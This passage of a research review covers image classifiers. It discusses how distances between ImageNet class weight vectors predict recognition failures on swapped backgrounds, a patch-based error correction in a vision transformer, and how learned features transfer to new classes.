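| 0 to 0.5 | 51 |
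| above 0.5 | 25 |

If distance had no effect and the groups varied independently, only about 3 of the 260 would exceed 0.5 by chance, so most of the 25 are probably real reversals. Natural scenes such as fields and sea mostly produced the strong declines, while rises were more common in human settings such as rooms and streets. The researchers suggest that natural scenes create firmer expectations about what belongs in them, but they did not test this.

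Differences in object difficulty could also produce the pattern. Many natural backgrounds come from photographs of animals, so their nearest classes are other animals and their farthest are artefacts. For many human settings, the order is reversed. If cut-out animals are easier to recognise than cut-out artefacts, accuracy will fall with distance on these natural backgrounds and rise with distance on these human settings, even if the background has no influence. Subtracting each object's accuracy on a plain background before computing the scores for individual backgrounds would correct for this, but the current scores do not include that step.

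### Which distances reproduce the fall

The consensus comes from ImageNet classifiers, and most of the models tested are ImageNet classifiers too. To check whether the result depends on this, the researchers kept every prediction and re-sorted the same pictures by other measures of distance.

Three of these used DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE, networks that had learned from images without labels. The team froze each one and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, to recognise the ImageNet classes from its features. They compared the probe's class weight vectors as before. Another two measures, called retrieval distances, used no probe. They depend on how similar an image is to its closest matches in another class, judged by DINOv2's features.

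| Source of the distances | Rank correlation with the consensus | Drop in accuracy, nearest to farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers (the consensus) | 1 | 14.5 points |
| MAE with a probe | 0.56 | 12.5 |
| DINOv2 with a probe | 0.24 | 10.2 |
| DINOv1 with a probe | 0.25 | 8.1 |
| The three probes combined | 0.50 | 12.0 |
| DINOv2, best-matching image | 0.43 | −2.2 |
| DINOv2, five best matches | 0.43 | −2.1 |

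The two DINOv2 methods start from the same features, but only the probe reproduces the fall in accuracy. With retrieval distances, accuracy drops at first and then recovers to slightly above its starting level. With distances between CLIP's text vectors, accuracy also recovers for most models, but not for CLIP itself. WordNet distances give a U-shaped curve for every model, even though WordNet was more useful for comparing models by their mistakes.

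Bersch and colleagues conclude that the relevant distances are those between the directions a classifier uses to tell classes apart. When an object and its background suggest different classes, the classifier's last layer determines which one it predicts. General resemblance between images, or between the meanings of words, does not measure the distances between those directions.

The comparison is good evidence that the fall does not depend on the ten original classifiers. It is weaker evidence about why the other measures fail, because it uses raw accuracy. Each measure puts different objects at the far end, and some objects are easier than others, so retrieval distances may place more of the easy ones there. Repeating the object-difficulty correction for each measure would settle this. The probes are also not fully independent, since they learned from the same ImageNet labels.

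### A model's own map against the shared one

Eight of the ten classifiers used to build the consensus were also among the 35 tested. If the method were circular, these eight should show the largest drops. Their average drop was 15.4 points, compared with 17.2 for six related models that were not used to build the consensus and 13.3 for 21 models from other families.

For seven of the eight classifiers that contributed weights, the model's own class distances predicted its failures about as well as the other classifiers' distances did. When the researchers sorted the pictures by each contributor's weights in turn, the drop for these seven averaged 11.4 points with the model's own distances and 11.1 with the others', and only three had a larger drop with their own. ResNet-101 had a drop of 24.3 points with its own distances and 10.9 with the others', but its distances also produced an average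 drop of 20.5 points in the other 34 models, so they do not capture anything specific to ResNet-101.

One possible reason is that the researchers did not subtract the mean weight vector before taking cosines. If a network's class weights share a large common component, the classes that deviate most from it appear far from all the others, and these classes may be hard for any model.

Across the eight contributing models, the drop averaged 13.0 points with each model's own distances and 15.4 with the consensus distances. The consensus therefore predicts a model's failures slightly better than the model's own distances do, probably because averaging removes noise from the individual matrices.

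A shared map cannot explain why one model loses 9 points and another 19, since it assigns both the same distances. The size of the loss seems to be a stable property of the model, because the drops measured with the original consensus and with the combined probes had a correlation of 0.97 across the 35 models. Models can also differ in whether a background helps. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that removing the scene raised object recognition from 62% to 71% in one vision-language model, LLaVA, but lowered it from 91% to 76% in another, InternVL.

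### Errors inside one transformer

To examine individual errors, Bersch and colleagues studied a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 75,000 of the pictures. They applied its last layer separately to each of the 196 image patches to get a predicted class for each patch. In 14.1% of the pictures, the model's final prediction was wrong even though at least 20 patches were classified correctly. In these cases, the right class was nearly always among the model's top five predictions.

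They then tried swapping the first and second answers when the two scores were close and the patches for the second formed a tighter cluster. This corrected 4,523 of these errors but spoiled 953 right answers. When they also required the two classes to be far apart on the map, the swap corrected 4,277 errors and spoiled only 456 right answers. Class distance helps because swapping two dog breeds is riskier than swapping a dog and its unlikely background. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but the researchers measured this on the same pictures they had used to choose the rule. The rule added 0.9 to 1.9 points in four other transformers.

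### Hard pairings that many classifiers share

A separate experiment supports the finding that failures are largely shared, but also shows how much an average over distances can hide. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut out eight kinds of object and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way to give each object a different background, then tested the other half on new photographs, excluding those that pasting alone had affected. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

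Most of the difference came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. When Li removed those objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Unfamiliar surroundings could explain the result for trucks, since the sea appears in 2% of the truck photographs in the source collection. They do not explain the result for aeroplanes, because 37% of aeroplane photographs include a building.

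The effect also depended strongly on the object. In the half of the classifiers used to choose the pairing, a building behind an aeroplane lowered accuracy by 51 points compared with a grey background, while sky lowered it by 5. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. One likely reason is that Li added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes under each label, and "dog" has more than a hundred. A useful forecast of failures would have to account for the particular object and background, which a single distance does not do.

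### Classes the network never learned

The objects in these tests belonged to trained classes, but a network's features are often used for new classes too, for example to sort photographs of bird species that were not in its training set. Features would plausibly work better for a new class that lies close to a trained one.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, worked out when this should hold for a simple two-layer network after one training step. If the network is trained on equal numbers of images from two classes, such as husky and lorry, the training step depends on a direction $\beta$, which is half the difference between the average husky image and the average lorry image. A new class with average image $\mu$ has a similarity to the training data of $\beta\cdot\mu$, which is positive if the class is on the husky side and negative if it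 is on the lorry side.

The theory concerns two properties of the features. Cohesion measures how similar two images of the same new class are, and separability how dissimilar images of two different new classes are. Keeping only the first term of the researchers' formula for what training adds, and leaving out a constant factor, gives

$$\text{cohesion} = (\beta\cdot\mu)^2, \qquad \text{separability} = -(\beta\cdot\mu_1)(\beta\cdot\mu_2)$$

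If wolf has a similarity of 2 and bus −2, both have a cohesion of 4, and their separability is also 4. If fox also has a similarity of 2, it is just as cohesive, but its separability from wolf is −4. Training has pulled the two together because both resemble huskies. A class with a similarity of 0 gains nothing from training, and its features are no better than random. So closeness to a trained class makes a new class more cohesive, but two new classes are harder to separate when they are close to the same trained one.

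Experiments on artificial data agreed with the theory, with some exceptions in deeper networks. The team then trained ResNets on cars, birds, shop products or clothing and tested them on other classes from all four collections. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in feature space belonged to the same class. In 29 of 32 comparisons, training on the matching collection gave the best result. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on cars scored 92.7% on car classes it had not seen, while one trained on birds scored 43.9% on the same classes.

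### Whether closeness to a class mean predicts transfer

That result compares broad kinds of object, but Yoo and colleagues also measured closeness directly, as the highest cosine between the mean of a new class and the mean of any trained class. They report that closeness is usually greatest for the matching collection. Their tables can be compared to check how well closeness predicts the results in 16 cases, one for each pairing of four networks with four test collections.

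| Task | Right in | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of four training collections by matching the kind of object | 14 of 16 | 4 |
| Pick the best of four by median closeness | 11 of 16 | 4 |
| Pick the best of the three unrelated collections by median closeness | 4 of 16, plus a tie | about 5 |

Closeness thus reflects whether the training set contains the right kind of object, which one can usually tell without a map. When the training set is known to lack that kind of object, closeness gives no useful guidance in these data.

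Closeness can also be badly misleading. A ResNet-50 trained on birds from random weights had the highest median closeness of the four on both tests, 0.95 for new birds and 0.85 for cars, but the lowest scores, 6.6% and 7.3%. When a network has learned too little to spread its features out, the features of all images point in much the same direction, so every new class looks close to a trained one. The highest cosine also tends to be larger when there are more trained classes to compare with, and the product collection has 11,316 while the car collection has 98. Because the published figures are averages over whole collections, they do not show whether the new classes nearest to a trained mean are the ones that transfer best.

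An experiment by Yoo and colleagues gives more direct support for the warning about two new classes near the same trained one. They found the trained class that each new class was most often labelled as, and kept only one new class per label. Scores were 2.3 points higher on average than after removing equally many classes at random, and higher in 53 of 64 comparisons. However, new classes that receive the same label probably look alike, and removing lookalikes makes the task easier for any network.

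Adding related classes to the training set often helped too. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights improved from 27.0% to 44.9% on new cars when 40 vehicle classes from ImageNet were added, but only to 31.6% with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. However, a ResNet-50 trained the same way did best on birds and clothing with all 1,000.

### Other evidence on new classes

Studies of class discovery, in which a program must sort unlabelled images into new classes, also give mixed results. Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025), in *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, found that simple drawn shapes were easier to sort when the new classes lay between known classes than when they lay outside the range of the known classes. With photographs of 200 bird species, they found no consistent difference in how easily new species were sorted, whether those species came from the same families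 as the known ones or from different families. *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance* (2023) reports that labels from distant classes can lead to worse results than features learned without any labels.

The nearest trained class may be uninformative for images very unlike the training set. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) examined ImageNet predictions for microscope images and for rangoli, decorative floor patterns from India. Predictions for each kind were scattered across many unrelated classes, whereas pictures of cats, dogs and cars mostly received labels from the right group. A single average for rangoli would not show this scatter.

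Sometimes the aim is only to detect images that belong to no trained class. These are hard to detect when the classifier places them near trained classes, because they then look like ordinary images classified with confidence. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that distances measured with CLIP may not reveal such cases, because detection depends on where the classifier in use places the image.

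According to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), the tight, well-separated classes that neural collapse produces make unfamiliar images easier to detect, but the same compression may remove variety that new classes need. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes that, for a model to learn new classes from a few examples, the images of a class need to be compact only along the directions that separate it from other classes, and can vary freely along the rest. The distance between two class means does not measure how much the images vary along any of these directions.
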